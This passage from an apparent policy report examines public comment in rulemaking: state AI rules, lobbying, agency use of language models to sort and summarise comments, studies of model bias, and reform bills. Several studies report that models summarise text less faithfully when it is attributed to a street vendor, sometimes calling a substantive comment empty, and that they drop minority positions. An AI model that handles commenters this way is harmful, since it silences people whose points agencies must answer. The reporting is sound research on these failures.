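The first formal draft from California's agency, in November 2024, covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, which included software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the draft's reach and cost. Privacy groups, including EPIC, also filed comments in February 2025. In April, Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in a letter about the burden on business, and the agency's board advanced a narrower text soon afterwards. The final rules cover technology only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.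 A business can stay outside the rules if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

Colorado's Standard 2 uses almost the same criteria as California's threshold: whether the decision-maker reviewed other information, understood the subject and could have decided differently. Colorado's test is still broader, because it presumes that a score mattered unless the business shows otherwise. But the resemblance suggests that a concession in one state can become a starting point in the next. SIFMA asked Colorado for a "human-involvement standard", and CCIA cited California's threshold by name. EPIC also recommended California's rules to Colorado as a model for definitions and disclosures, although California's definition favoured EPIC's opponents.

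A trade association that works in every state can easily reuse in Colorado an argument that succeeded in California. National advocacy groups can do the same, and EPIC's letter draws on its earlier testimony and scorecards. A tenants' group in Colorado would first have to find out about the California rules, which a language model could make much easier.

### Federal requests for comment without a binding rule

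The federal government has also asked for comments on AI when it was not writing a binding rule. In February 2025 the White House science office asked what its AI Action Plan should contain, and it received more than 10,000 comments in about five weeks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used its comment to ask for relief from state AI laws. Under the plan, published in July, agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. OpenAI may have influenced this provision, but the administration already wanted lighter regulation, and other companies had made similar requests.

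In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI, after a similar provision had failed in Congress. In the order he criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name, arguing that it might force models to produce false results. He also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when a state law requiring changes to truthful AI output would conflict with federal law. The FTC addressed the subject in its 2026 proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, which it opened for public comment.

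A comment in either docket has much less legal force than one on a proposed rule, because agencies generally do not have to answer significant comments on plans and policy statements. A policy statement can still matter a good deal, since companies and states can learn from it whom the agency is likely to pursue.

Officials can read the letters they like and ignore the rest, which removes one of the main reasons to expect AI drafting to help newcomers. A familiar name or a meeting probably counts for more. Companies also have less reason to reveal private data when they aren't building a record for court. That may partly explain the sparse citations that Tran and colleagues found in business letters, since many of the dockets they studied were requests for information.

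### Lobbyists on AI issues

The best available measure of the resources behind these letters is a count of federal lobbyists by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate AI. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022.

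Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of these, or 82%. The remaining 1,094 involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients.

| Client | Lobbyists on AI issues, 2025 |
|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 91 |
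| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
| Intuit | 51 |
| Amazon | 48 |
| Adobe | 48 |

The figures probably overstate how much lobbyists work on AI. A lobbyist who mentioned it once in a year counts the same as one who worked on nothing else, and the Chamber's 91 lobbyists handle many subjects. But the search would have missed filings that used vaguer terms such as "energy infrastructure". The figures count people, not money, and cover federal lobbying, not letters to Colorado officials. A count of lobbyists cannot by itself support Tanglis and O'Grady's claim that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation.

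Even so, these problems can't fully explain a ratio of more than four to one. The ratio also roughly indicates who can write three letters on one state's rules, as the Chamber did. Corporate interests also work through channels that lobbying disclosures don't show. At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets, data centre companies have turned to the meetings where interested parties negotiate rules. A consulting firm run by the commission's former chairman Richard Glick represents the Data Center Coalition in those talks for one regional market. The coalition's members include OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

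### AI developers as commenters and toolmakers

NetChoice (2026) told Colorado that its members build, deploy and integrate the technologies in question and would be regulated under both acts. These companies have an ordinary interest in the rules, as refiners do in fuel standards, but they may also supply the software that other people use to write their comments. A parent who asks a public chatbot for help with a comment on Colorado's chatbot rules may be using a product that those rules would regulate, made by a company that wants them changed.

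No evidence from these dockets shows that a model favours its maker's side, which is the most obvious worry. DOCKETBench compared models' positions with those of broad types of commenter, not with those of the companies that built the models. In a simple, direct test, researchers could ask models from several companies to comment on the same AI rule on behalf of the same consumer, then check whether each model's comments agreed with its maker's filing more often than the other models' comments did.

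A less obvious bias could come from gpt-5-mini's tendency to draft comments that request clearer definitions instead of opposing a provision. In Colorado, both lenders and consumers wanted "materially influence" clarified, so a request that didn't say how to clarify it would have served the lenders as well as the consumers. A consumer who wanted Standard 1 would have had to tell the model so.

A consumer group that develops its arguments in a chatbot also gives the chatbot's maker its draft, and possibly its strategy, before the docket closes. The contract and the company's conduct determine whether anyone there could or would read this material, and there is no sign that anyone has done so in these dockets. A group worried about privacy can run a downloadable model on its own computers.

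Developers' knowledge of their own systems probably matters more than any of this. Under Colorado's August draft, a business would break the law if it couldn't explain how the software influenced a decision. How hard it is to comply depends on whether a system's reasons can be recovered, and the developer knows far more about this than a consumer group or the state. The state asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests or admit that they had done none, and the companies best able to answer are the ones that would have to comply.

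None of the Colorado filers discussed here is known to have disclosed whether AI helped write its comments. The state's notice covers the deadlines, the comment portal and the hearing but has no question about drafting tools, so the filers' silence is weak evidence of whether they used AI.

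## How agencies cope with large dockets, with and without AI

In the summer of 2026, reporters said a federal grants proposal had drawn about 500,000 comments. The White House's Office of Management and Budget wanted to revise the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules for federal grants. Regulations.gov showed 496,606 comments received, but Marcum and Haddad, who had been testing the site's counter, put the true figure at a little over 164,000, the number of comments the agency had posted.

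Until September, anyone could inflate a docket's comment total. People who attached a file to a comment had to say whether it contained comments from more than one person or entity, and if so how many. The site accepted any number from 1 to 999,999 and added it to the total. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. An organisation delivering a petition with 50,000 signatures could honestly enter that number, so some of the extra 332,000 in the grants docket may be real people, but nobody has shown who entered them.

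The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4. On September 10 it relabelled the count to make clear that it includes unpublished comments, but it did not correct the old totals. In October the site still showed 656,575 comments received and four posted on an FAA maintenance order for a single Airbus model. This was an outlier. Most totals in Marcum and Haddad's random sample of 300 proposed rules were close to the number posted. Large gaps can also have a legitimate cause. EPA posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, so its 2026 rule on which waters federal law protects showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted.

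Neither number measures how much work a docket will take, which depends on how many different points the comments make and how long staff need to find them.

### From the inbox to the final rule

Staff first have to extract the text of each comment, which is often in an attached file. Fan and Yao's software extracted the text from 92.4% of a sample of EPA attachments, but some files needed character recognition or an image-reading model. A tool that reads only the comment box would miss many of the longest letters from organisations.

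Staff then set aside duplicates, which software detects well when people have copied a text. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, discarded 6,923 of the 9,438 comments in two federal dockets as near-duplicates. Some near-copies need a second look because they add facts that the other copies lack. For example, a tenant who signs a campaign letter about the invented heating rule may add the dates her boiler failed.

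A reader then codes each remaining letter by dividing it into passages and tagging them by issue, such as the repair deadline or the cost estimate. Someone gathers the passages on each issue into a summary for the engineers, economists and lawyers, who decide whether the points are right. The agency then answers the significant points in the final rule and changes the text where it agrees.

Comment software now helps with most of these steps, according to slides by Erickson (2026) on how practitioners use AI. It can extract text from attachments, group duplicates, guess what kind of commenter wrote a letter and sort letters by theme. Some people also paste comments into a chatbot and ask for the main themes.

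### A million copies and 5,000 letters

Suppose staff need 40 hours to group the duplicates in a docket and check the groups, one hour to read and code each remaining letter, and eight hours to answer each distinct point. The table compares three invented dockets. In the third, a campaign uses a language model to reword one letter for each of its 5,000 supporters, and the grouping software fails to recognise the versions as copies.

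| Hours of staff time | A million copies of one letter | 5,000 different technical letters | 5,000 rewordings of one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping duplicates | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Reading and coding | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Answering distinct points | 24 (3 points) | 2,400 (300 points) | 24 (3 points) |
| Total | 65 | 7,440 | 5,064 |

The million copies take one person less than two weeks. The 5,000 technical letters take more than 100 times as long, about a year's work for four people. The rewordings yield the least for the time spent, because staff spend 5,000 hours on them to find three points.

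Real technical letters may take far longer than an hour. Cadmus' *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026) reports that EPA's proposed limits on PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in drinking water drew about 1,700 unique submissions, each needing "weeks" of review, categorisation and response. At two weeks each, that would be 65 years of work for one person. The true figure may be lower, because staff can answer many letters at once and Cadmus, a consultancy that sells help with this task, has reason to overstate the work.

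Software that recognised the same argument in different words would cut the work on the third docket back to about 65 hours. It would help less with the second docket, where even perfect software could save at most 5,000 of the 7,440 hours, because people would still have to decide whether each of the 300 points was right.

### The tools agencies have built

At least ten federal agencies, including the Interior, Agriculture and Justice departments, use language models to analyse comments, according to *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a 2025 conference abstract. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published the most useful descriptions of this use, in the inventory of AI uses that Congress requires from agencies.

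One HHS pilot used a language model to help analyze comments on a proposal to improve Head Start, the federal preschool programme for children from poor families. According to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, policy experts chose most of the topics. The model tagged segments of the comments by topic, sentiment and intent, such as a question or a suggestion, and drafted a summary for each topic. Specialists from the Office of Head Start then reviewed the comments topic by topic and refined the drafts. HHS retired the tool in February 2024, and its entry gives no accuracy figures.

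People controlled the start and the end of that process, which is its main strength. It is probably weakest at handling comments on topics the experts had not thought to list.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, has worked on two tools. The first groups similar comments so that staff can read them together. Staff still read every comment because, according to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review*, the law requires manual review. That is a cautious reading, because section 553 requires agencies to consider comments but doesn't specify how they must read them.

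The second tool uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports the proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The CDC began developing it in July 2023 on comments about a quarantine rule for arrivals from abroad. It chose generative AI because software trained on one rule's comments might not work on the next rule, according to HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*. Asked whether it had documented its training and evaluation data, the CDC answered that the documentation was "missing or not available". The agency was nevertheless using the tool by August 2026, according to Lee (2026) in Bloomberg Environment's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

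Stance is an odd thing to build a tool for, since comments are not votes.

Lee also reports that the Department of Transportation (DOT) uses agentic AI, software that carries out several steps on its own, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. In *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, a strategy for 2026 and 2027, DOT promises "AI-assisted rulemaking" that analyses technical data and public feedback to give innovators a faster path to market. The department has also begun drafting rules with AI. Undark (2026) cites a staff member who learned in a briefing that the department had used AI to draft an FAA rule, then still unpublished. Public Citizen, which opposes the practice, quotes no official policy but reports one employee's account that the department's rule writers would only proofread drafts from Google's Gemini.

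The same group describes a planned government tool called SweetREX that would find regulations to repeal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule, with human oversight at the agency's discretion. AEI's *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet* (2025) reports an early test of this idea that went badly, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted a final transportation rule from the proposal and all the comments on it. Models have improved a great deal since then.

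No accuracy figures for the tools at HHS or the Transportation Department appear to be public, but outside researchers have tested general-purpose models on similar tasks.

### Four models sort the same comments

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-3.1-pro, GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Medium on 1,260 comments about an Agriculture Department proposal on which foods shops must stock if they accept SNAP benefits (food stamps). Each model labeled every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument in one or two words. The team then repeated the exercise with a list of 17 categories, based on one that nutrition researchers drew up for the same docket in 2018.

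The researchers checked the results against 150 comments they had labelled themselves. The models identified the stance correctly 91–96% of the time, regardless of how the researchers worded the request. The models were much worse at choosing the right theme from the experts' list: Gemini was right 70% of the time, GPT-5.4 63%, Llama 55% and Mistral 41%. Mistral had been the best at identifying stance in the first exercise, so an agency that chose its model by testing stance would have picked the worst one at sorting arguments.

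The models also disagreed with one another.

| How the four models labelled a comment | Models' own labels | Experts' categories |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They chose two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% figure overstates the disagreement. The researchers grouped similar labels before comparing them, but the groups depend on a cut-off they had to choose. Many comments also make more than one argument, so two models can pick different themes and both be right. Najera and colleagues agree, and they regard the disagreement as information about the comment that the experts' list mostly hides.

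In one of their examples, a convenience store worker opposed a requirement to display a set number of units of each product, because perishable food would spoil. Gemini labelled the comment "Inventory waste", while Llama and Mistral both labelled it "small business impact". A summary of the comments labelled "small business impact" could easily leave out the point about spoilage, which the agency would have to answer, perhaps by lowering the number for fresh food.

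Najera and colleagues propose running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. On this docket, even with the experts' list, staff would have to read 883 of the 1,260 comments, saving less than a third of the reading. They could instead read only the 266 comments on which the models chose three or more themes or disagreed about stance. But all four models can also agree on a label that misses a comment's main point.

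The study covers one docket, and its 150 reference labels reflect one team's reading. Unlike most tests, though, it measured the part of the work that matters to an agency's lawyers.

### The street vendor and the financial analyst

Kim and colleagues tested whether a model summarises the same comment differently depending on who appears to have written it. They took 182 comments from the two dockets, one at the Interior Department and one on air quality at EPA, and removed every sign of who had written them. They then added a name and an occupation, either "financial analyst" or "street vendor". The names varied in the race and gender they suggested, which gave 32 combinations. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all available to federal agencies, summarised each version, and the researchers compared these summaries with summaries of the same comment with no identity attached.

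Occupation consistently affected the summaries. When the label was "street vendor", summaries were about 1% less similar in meaning to the original, their tone shifted by about 3%, and they read 0.7 school grades simpler. All eight models lost more of the meaning with this label, and the gap was largest in Anthropic's Claude models (about 1.3%) and smallest in Google's Gemini models (about 0.9%). Gender had no effect. Apparent racial differences in some tests came from particular names and disappeared when the researchers changed the prompt.

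An average loss of 1% would not trouble most commenters, since the typical summary only rephrased a few words or softened some of the hedging. The extreme cases are more worrying. One model summarised an EPA comment in detail when it had no label, but when the same text was attributed to a street vendor, the summary included the sentence "No further substantive feedback was provided". An agency that relied on that summary would not know that the comment raised a point to answer.

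Software produced these numbers by comparing texts, and no person judged whether the arguments had been preserved. Kim and colleagues chose two occupations far apart in prestige, had the models summarise one comment at a time and used a one-sentence instruction. Agency systems may behave better or worse. FedRAMP, the government's security certification for cloud services, doesn't test for any of this.

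Agencies could remove names and job titles before a model reads the comments, which would cost little and do no harm for most comments. But a commenter's job sometimes supports her claim. If a woman who has repaired boilers for twenty years writes that a ten-day deadline is unnecessary, the agency should know about that experience.

### Who drops out of a summary

Summaries leave things out, and points that few people make are the easiest to drop. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a large test based on opinions and ratings from 7,500 Americans, found that models' summaries under-represented minority positions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that models summarising parliamentary debates left out some speakers depending on their party and when they spoke. Most of the errors were omissions, and the models seldom misquoted anyone. Summarising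 each speech first and then the whole debate reduced the problem.

The 2026 proposal to change Head Start's rules shows how small such a group can be. Turtle Talk's *What the Record Shows* (2026) counted more than 9,200 comments, of which 46, or about one in 200, discussed Tribal programmes, Indigenous children or other Tribal concerns. A list of the ten most common themes would almost certainly omit them, though they might raise a legal or practical problem that none of the others mention. Unlike most small groups of commenters, the Tribes also had a consultation with the Office of Head Start, which planned to add their testimony to the record.

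People who write informally may also lose influence. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that models learn to summarise from news articles and government reports, so they are more likely to misread or overlook comments in plainer language from marginalised groups. Kim and colleagues found partial support for this. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes to comments hardly changed the summaries, but comments with weaker arguments, looser organisation and simpler vocabulary got less faithful ones. The gap between street vendor and analyst also seemed to widen for these comments, though the researchers call this result exploratory.

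A newcomer could therefore improve her chances by having a chatbot organise her letter. This may help most when the agency also uses a model to read comments. She would need to check that the draft still makes her actual objection, since models tend to write requests for clearer definitions instead.

Well-resourced actors have less to fear from a bad summary. Their letters are easy to sort because they usually have headings, an executive summary and a numbered list of requests. If a summary still omits a trade association's point, the association's staff will notice and call the agency, and its lawyers can raise the omission in court. Spangher and colleagues argue that tools for reading comments should be judged by whose views they convey rather than by how fluent they sound. None of the agencies discussed here has published such a test.

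### What a missed comment costs

An agency that uses a model to find significant comments takes a legal risk each time the model misses one. One badly answered objection was enough to block EPA's plan in *Ohio*, the ozone case, and a judge would treat an overlooked objection the same way whether a person or a program had missed it.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, compares language models to capable junior employees whose work a manager has to check. He argues that agencies should not use them where checking the work would take as much effort as doing it. For example, a lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but not a claim that it is consistent with all of them.

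Ascher is unsure whether reading comments passes his test. Someone may have to read all 5,000 letters to confirm that a summary of them omits nothing important.

Suppose that 100 of the 300 distinct points in the docket of technical letters in the table above appear in only one letter each, and that the model misses 2% of the points it reads, at random. It will almost never lose a point that appears in dozens of letters, but on average it will lose two of the 100 that appear once. If staff then spend 500 hours rereading a random tenth of the letters, they have only a 19% chance of finding at least one of those two. They would have a quite accurate estimate of the model's 2% miss rate, but they probably still wouldn't know which important points it had lost. In reality the misses would not be random, since unusual or badly expressed points are harder to recognise.

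Ascher suggests two ways to test a model without rereading everything. An agency could have it summarise the comments on an old rule and compare the result with the analysis its staff wrote at the time. It could also pick some comments on a new rule that it already considers significant and check that the model's summary includes them. The first test may overstate the model's ability, because the model could have seen the old final rule in training, including the agency's own summary of the comments. The second mainly tests whether the model catches comments that staff found easy to recognise. Both tests would be much better than the documentation that the CDC reported.

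In Lee's article, former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI. One reason in the article is that agencies must use reasoned decision-making, but experts generally can't explain how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This seems a smaller risk than missing a comment, because courts review the reasons in the final rule, and nobody can fully explain how an official decided that a letter was unimportant either. The objection is stronger if the model also wrote those reasons.

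### The case for letting models read

The case for using AI to read comments begins with heavy workloads and reduced staff. Steven Bradbury, the deputy transportation secretary, told a conference that his department gets tens of thousands of comments on complicated rules and needs to digest them quickly, CDO Magazine reports. The CDC expects that sorting comments by theme will let staff work faster and ensure that the analysis covers every topic. The administration has also cut staff at many agencies while trying to repeal a great many rules.

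In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida describes and then criticises the usual argument that if software does the tedious parts, officials have more time for the substance of the rules. In the invented docket of technical letters, reading takes 5,000 hours, which may leave officials less than the 2,400 hours they need to decide whether the points are right.

Human readers also miss things, and none of the studies discussed here measured how much. Najera and colleagues had one person and the four models label the same 40 comments, then showed each of them the others' labels and let them revise. The person changed 21 labels, 12 of them to a reading that one of the models had already given. In one case, the person had thought a comment was about poor people's health, but a passage that a model had quoted showed that it was about everyone's. In nine cases, though, the person gave a reading that none of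 the models had given at first. The test was small, but it suggests that a reader with a model may notice more than either would alone.

That result favours using models to direct people's reading over using them to replace it. One practitioner in Erickson's slides does not let AI read the letters and report what is in them, but uses AI as "kind of like an indexing tool" that shows where to look. An official who has 300 letters on repair deadlines grouped together can read them faster and notice the one that differs. The Head Start pilot and the CDC's grouping tool both worked more or less this way. Indexing saves fewer hours than summarising, so an agency short of staff will be tempted to rely on summaries instead.

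Public Citizen does not want agencies to use AI in rulemaking at all. Skerry (2026) sets out this position in a memo for the group and recommends policies in case agencies use AI anyway. A complete ban would prevent agencies from using AI to index comments as well as to summarize them, and staff would have to sort machine-reworded letters by hand.

### Reading without engaging

Aida, a former editor of the *Harvard Law Review*, doubts that accuracy is the main problem. She imagines a housing department that uses AI to draft a proposal repealing a rule, analyse the comments and write the replies, with an official checking each draft. The public might get longer, more individual replies than before, but perhaps nobody at the agency would have read even the best comments in full or discussed them with a colleague. Congress wrote section 553 when only people could answer comments, and she thinks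 the work of writing an answer is part of how officials find out they are wrong.

The agency's instructions to the model also matter. An agency could tell it to "rebut and reject all critical comments". An employee given the same order might develop doubts while writing, but Aida expects that a model would not.

Aida acknowledges the objection that officials who have spent years on a proposal have often stopped listening long before any comments arrive. Love found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cite don't change the binding text, which gives that objection some support. If most answers only defend a decision the agency has already made, using a model to write them harms the public less than Aida fears. Her argument is strongest for the remaining third, where someone read a comment and changed the rule.

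Aida also warns that if replies become easy to produce, the case for simplifying the procedure could weaken. Critics have long argued that answering comments takes too much of agencies' time, and that argument fails if software can answer them in an afternoon. The public would then be left with a procedure that looks complete but has little effect.

### Who knows when an agency used AI

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that people who might challenge an agency's use of AI lack the information they would need to sue, because agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings and AI-written text can pass undetected. Courts make a challenge harder by applying the presumption of regularity, which means they assume that officials did their work properly unless someone shows otherwise. In her abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on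 Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Dooling accepts that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist with rules but reserves policy decisions for people. She adds that agencies' use of contractors to write rules had already weakened the assumption that agencies control their own drafting.

Dooling writes mainly about AI-drafted rules, but the same gap exists for comments. Readers cannot tell from a paragraph that begins "many commenters argued" whether an official, a contractor or a model read the comments.

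Her claim that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rules is slightly too broad. HHS's inventory links the Head Start pilot to a particular proposal and the CDC's stance tool to the 2023 quarantine rule. But a commenter would have had to search a list of AI projects to find this, and the inventory does not show which comments the tools misread. The Transportation Department's July 2026 policy, DOT (2026), also promises a public inventory. It commits the department to keeping records that AI generates or uses for as long as federal archive rules require, so some evidence may exist if a court asks for it.

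In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher thinks that existing law may already require agencies to disclose more about their use of AI. Courts have long held that agencies must disclose the critical facts and assumptions behind a proposal and explain their method when they rely on a computer model. Ascher admits that these duties may not cover every use of AI. Sorting comments by topic, for example, is very different from predicting how much ozone will drift across a state line.

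He therefore recommends using public comments to ask agencies about their use of AI. In a comment on a federal personnel rule, his organisation asked whether the agency had used AI, which product and prompts it had used, what the AI had produced, and how staff had checked the results. An agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes a legal argument for disclosure. Any commenter could copy these questions.

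Aida wants agencies to disclose their AI use and perhaps the models and prompts as well. The prompts would reveal the most. The public would learn little about how the housing agency had treated the tenants' letters from knowing only that it had used Gemini. The tenants would be reassured to learn that the agency had asked for a list of every objection, including those that only one person raised. If it had asked for a one-page summary of the main themes, they would know that their point had probably not reached anyone.

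## Proposals to change the comment process

Most reforms that legislators and officials have proposed since the net neutrality scandal deal with fraud and volume. Few would help a real group that means what it writes but runs out of volunteer hours, like the hypothetical tenants' group.

### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

The main bill in Congress comes from Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican. His first version, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (H.R. 7528; U.S. Congress, 2024), introduced in March 2024, would have required agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. It would also have required them to label comments from mass campaigns and, within a year, adopt a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments. The bill defined a comment as computer-generated if software, including AI, primarily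 generated its substance.

The definition depends on who supplied the content. Staff usually can't tell who did, and AI-text detectors don't measure it. The bill gave GAO two years to recommend ways of identifying such comments, but agencies would have had to write their policies a year before getting that advice.

The bill would also have let an agency post one copy of a mass comment, along with the number received. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, argued in the debate (Congressional Record, 2024) that the number would still show the volume of public sentiment. That is true for exact copies, but the bill allowed the same treatment for letters that modify a standard text, and some of those letters add facts. The agency would still have had to consider those facts, but outsiders couldn't have checked whether it did.

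Higgins told the House that computer-generated comments make it harder for agencies to "gauge public sentiment". That is a weak reason for the bill, because the comment process doesn't count votes. The burden on agency staff is a better reason. The Office of Congressman Clay Higgins (2024) also promoted the bill as "cutting down on" mass comments, although the bill's text describes them as "a vital part of the regulatory process".

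The House passed the bill by voice vote on May 6, 2024, according to LegiPlex. In December a Senate committee replaced the text with a requirement for annual reports from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and a GAO study, with no new money. FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on December 17 as its last action, and the bill expired with that Congress. The Senate version would have changed little, but its reports would have covered falsely attributed comments, which the House version never mentions. The House version would mainly have checked whether a commenter was human, so a person who filed a comment in someone else's name would have passed.

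U.S. Congress' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a new version numbered H.R. 9643, followed on July 13, 2026. The committee's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), keeps the human check, the labels and the policies, but drops the option to post a single copy. In House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said that he had changed the bill to address Democrats' concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". The vote was 24 to 19, with all voting Republicans in favor and all voting Democrats opposed, according to Legis1.

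Three of those Democrats (Eleanor Holmes Norton, Stephen Lynch and Raja Krishnamoorthi) had voted for the earlier version, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Roll Call* (2024). The new text is less strict on mass campaigns than the one they had supported. The tallies don't record their reasons, but they may have trusted the Biden administration's agencies more than the current ones to apply the bill.

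The text gives them some grounds for worry. Under one clause, nothing in it affects how an agency considers a mass comment, but no similar clause covers computer-generated comments. An agency could therefore adopt a policy of giving computer-generated comments little attention. Section 553 would still require the agency to consider them, but the policy would be easier to apply to a newcomer who filed what a chatbot wrote than to a law firm whose partner had rewritten the draft.

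LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) lists the committee vote as the bill's last action, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

### Checking who sent a comment

The least burdensome check tests only whether the sender is a person. In a November 2024 statement, Richard Revesz, then head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews rules, wrote that regulations.gov used the reCAPTCHA v2 test and that more checks were on the way. That year, researchers at ETH Zurich reported software that solved all of the test's image puzzles. Even a perfect test would not stop a person from submitting AI-written text or using someone else's name.

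A somewhat stronger check would be to email the address on each comment and post the comment only after someone clicks to confirm it. This might have prevented much of the uncertainty over the South Coast emails. Anyone who controls thousands of mailboxes could still get past it, but that takes more work than copying a list of names. The district is considering requiring human verification of all submissions, according to Planning Magazine.

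Proof of identity would be the strongest check. Bridget Dooling told Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* that if agencies required it, some people "will just not comment". She also asked how the harm from a false name compares with the harm of making it harder to comment.

If an agency required identification, the people most likely to stop commenting might be those with the most to tell it. A tenant may fear her landlord, and a mechanic may fear his employer. In one of the large dockets that Marcum and Paine discuss, the Census Bureau proposed to exclude undocumented immigrants from the count used to divide seats in Congress. An undocumented immigrant would be unlikely to show the government identification in order to object. Agencies could verify names privately and post comments without them, but that wouldn't reassure someone who fears the agency itself.

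Free speech law also limits compulsory identification. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that states may generally disclose the names of people who sign referendum petitions, partly because disclosure helps catch invalid signatures. Agencies have a weaker case for requiring names because they don't decide rules by counting comments.

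Identity matters more when a firm files thousands of comments for other people. After investigating the 2017 net neutrality comments, New York's attorney general recommended that campaign groups get valid consent, that agencies hold the groups and their vendors accountable, and that lawmakers strengthen the laws against impersonation. An agency could require bulk filers to keep a record of each person's consent, then ask for a random sample of those records. Someone who files a single comment would have nothing extra to do. Honest advocacy groups, which organise most mass comments, would have some extra work, but their platforms usually log who clicked and when.

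The law on false names is also unclear. Balla et al. wrote in 2022 that mass, computer-generated and misattributed comments had "not been found to violate federal law". The Administrative Conference recommended in 2021 that agencies should let people who find their names on comments they didn't send ask for those comments to be removed or made anonymous. In California, the Sierra Club wants prosecutors to use existing law, and has asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate.

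### California's bill on who counts as the public

California's Senate Bill 1159, by Democratic senator Christopher Cabaldon, would establish that an AI system is not a member of the public. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill would clarify terms such as "person", "interested person" and "member of the public" in several state laws on transparency and participation. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1159* (2026) dates its introduction to February 18, one day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation of the South Coast emails.

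Cabaldon argues that small local governments are already overwhelmed. In KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026), he asks how officials are supposed to find "three or four real human beings" in a flood of AI-generated messages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists local governments, environmental groups and an association of non-profits among the bill's supporters. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, a Sierra Club strategist cited the South Coast rules as an example of the problem.

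The bill would probably not have stopped the South Coast emails, because they came in people's names and the main complaint about them is impersonation. California's existing bot law doesn't cover them either, because it applies to deception meant to influence a sale or an election.

The bill is more useful against software that files comments or records requests on its own, which AI agents can now do easily. But officials might treat "an AI sent this" and "an AI helped write this" as the same thing, and a clerk could then set aside a resident's letter because she used a chatbot to tidy it. KALW's headline encourages that reading, so the bill would be safer if it expressly protected people who file AI-assisted comments.

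It is unclear whether the bill became law in 2026. The Assembly committee's analysis is the last documented step.

### Disclosing AI use, funders and data

An agency could ask commenters to tick a box if a model helped write their comment. H.R. 9643 does not require this, but agencies that want a policy on computer-generated comments may well choose it because it would cost little. Skerry, in the memo for Public Citizen, opposes any ban on people using AI to write or edit their comments and demands disclosure from agencies instead. She is stricter about campaigns, warning advocates against using vendors that generate comments with AI until more is known about them.

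If commenters were asked to tick a box when AI drafted their comments, honest newcomers would tick it, while a law firm could decide that its lawyers' edits made the draft their own. If officials then trusted ticked comments less, honest and inexperienced commenters would be at a disadvantage. An agency could avoid this by hiding the answers from the staff who read the comments and publishing the totals after the final rule. The totals would also give researchers figures on who uses models, which nobody has now.

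Requiring commenters to disclose their funders is a better idea. The public still doesn't know who paid for the South Coast campaign. Federal appeals courts already require groups that file friend-of-the-court briefs to state whether a party or any other outsider helped pay for them. The Stop Corporate Capture Act, which Democratic representative Pramila Jayapal has introduced more than once, would require commenters to disclose who funded the research they submit. Congress has not passed it.

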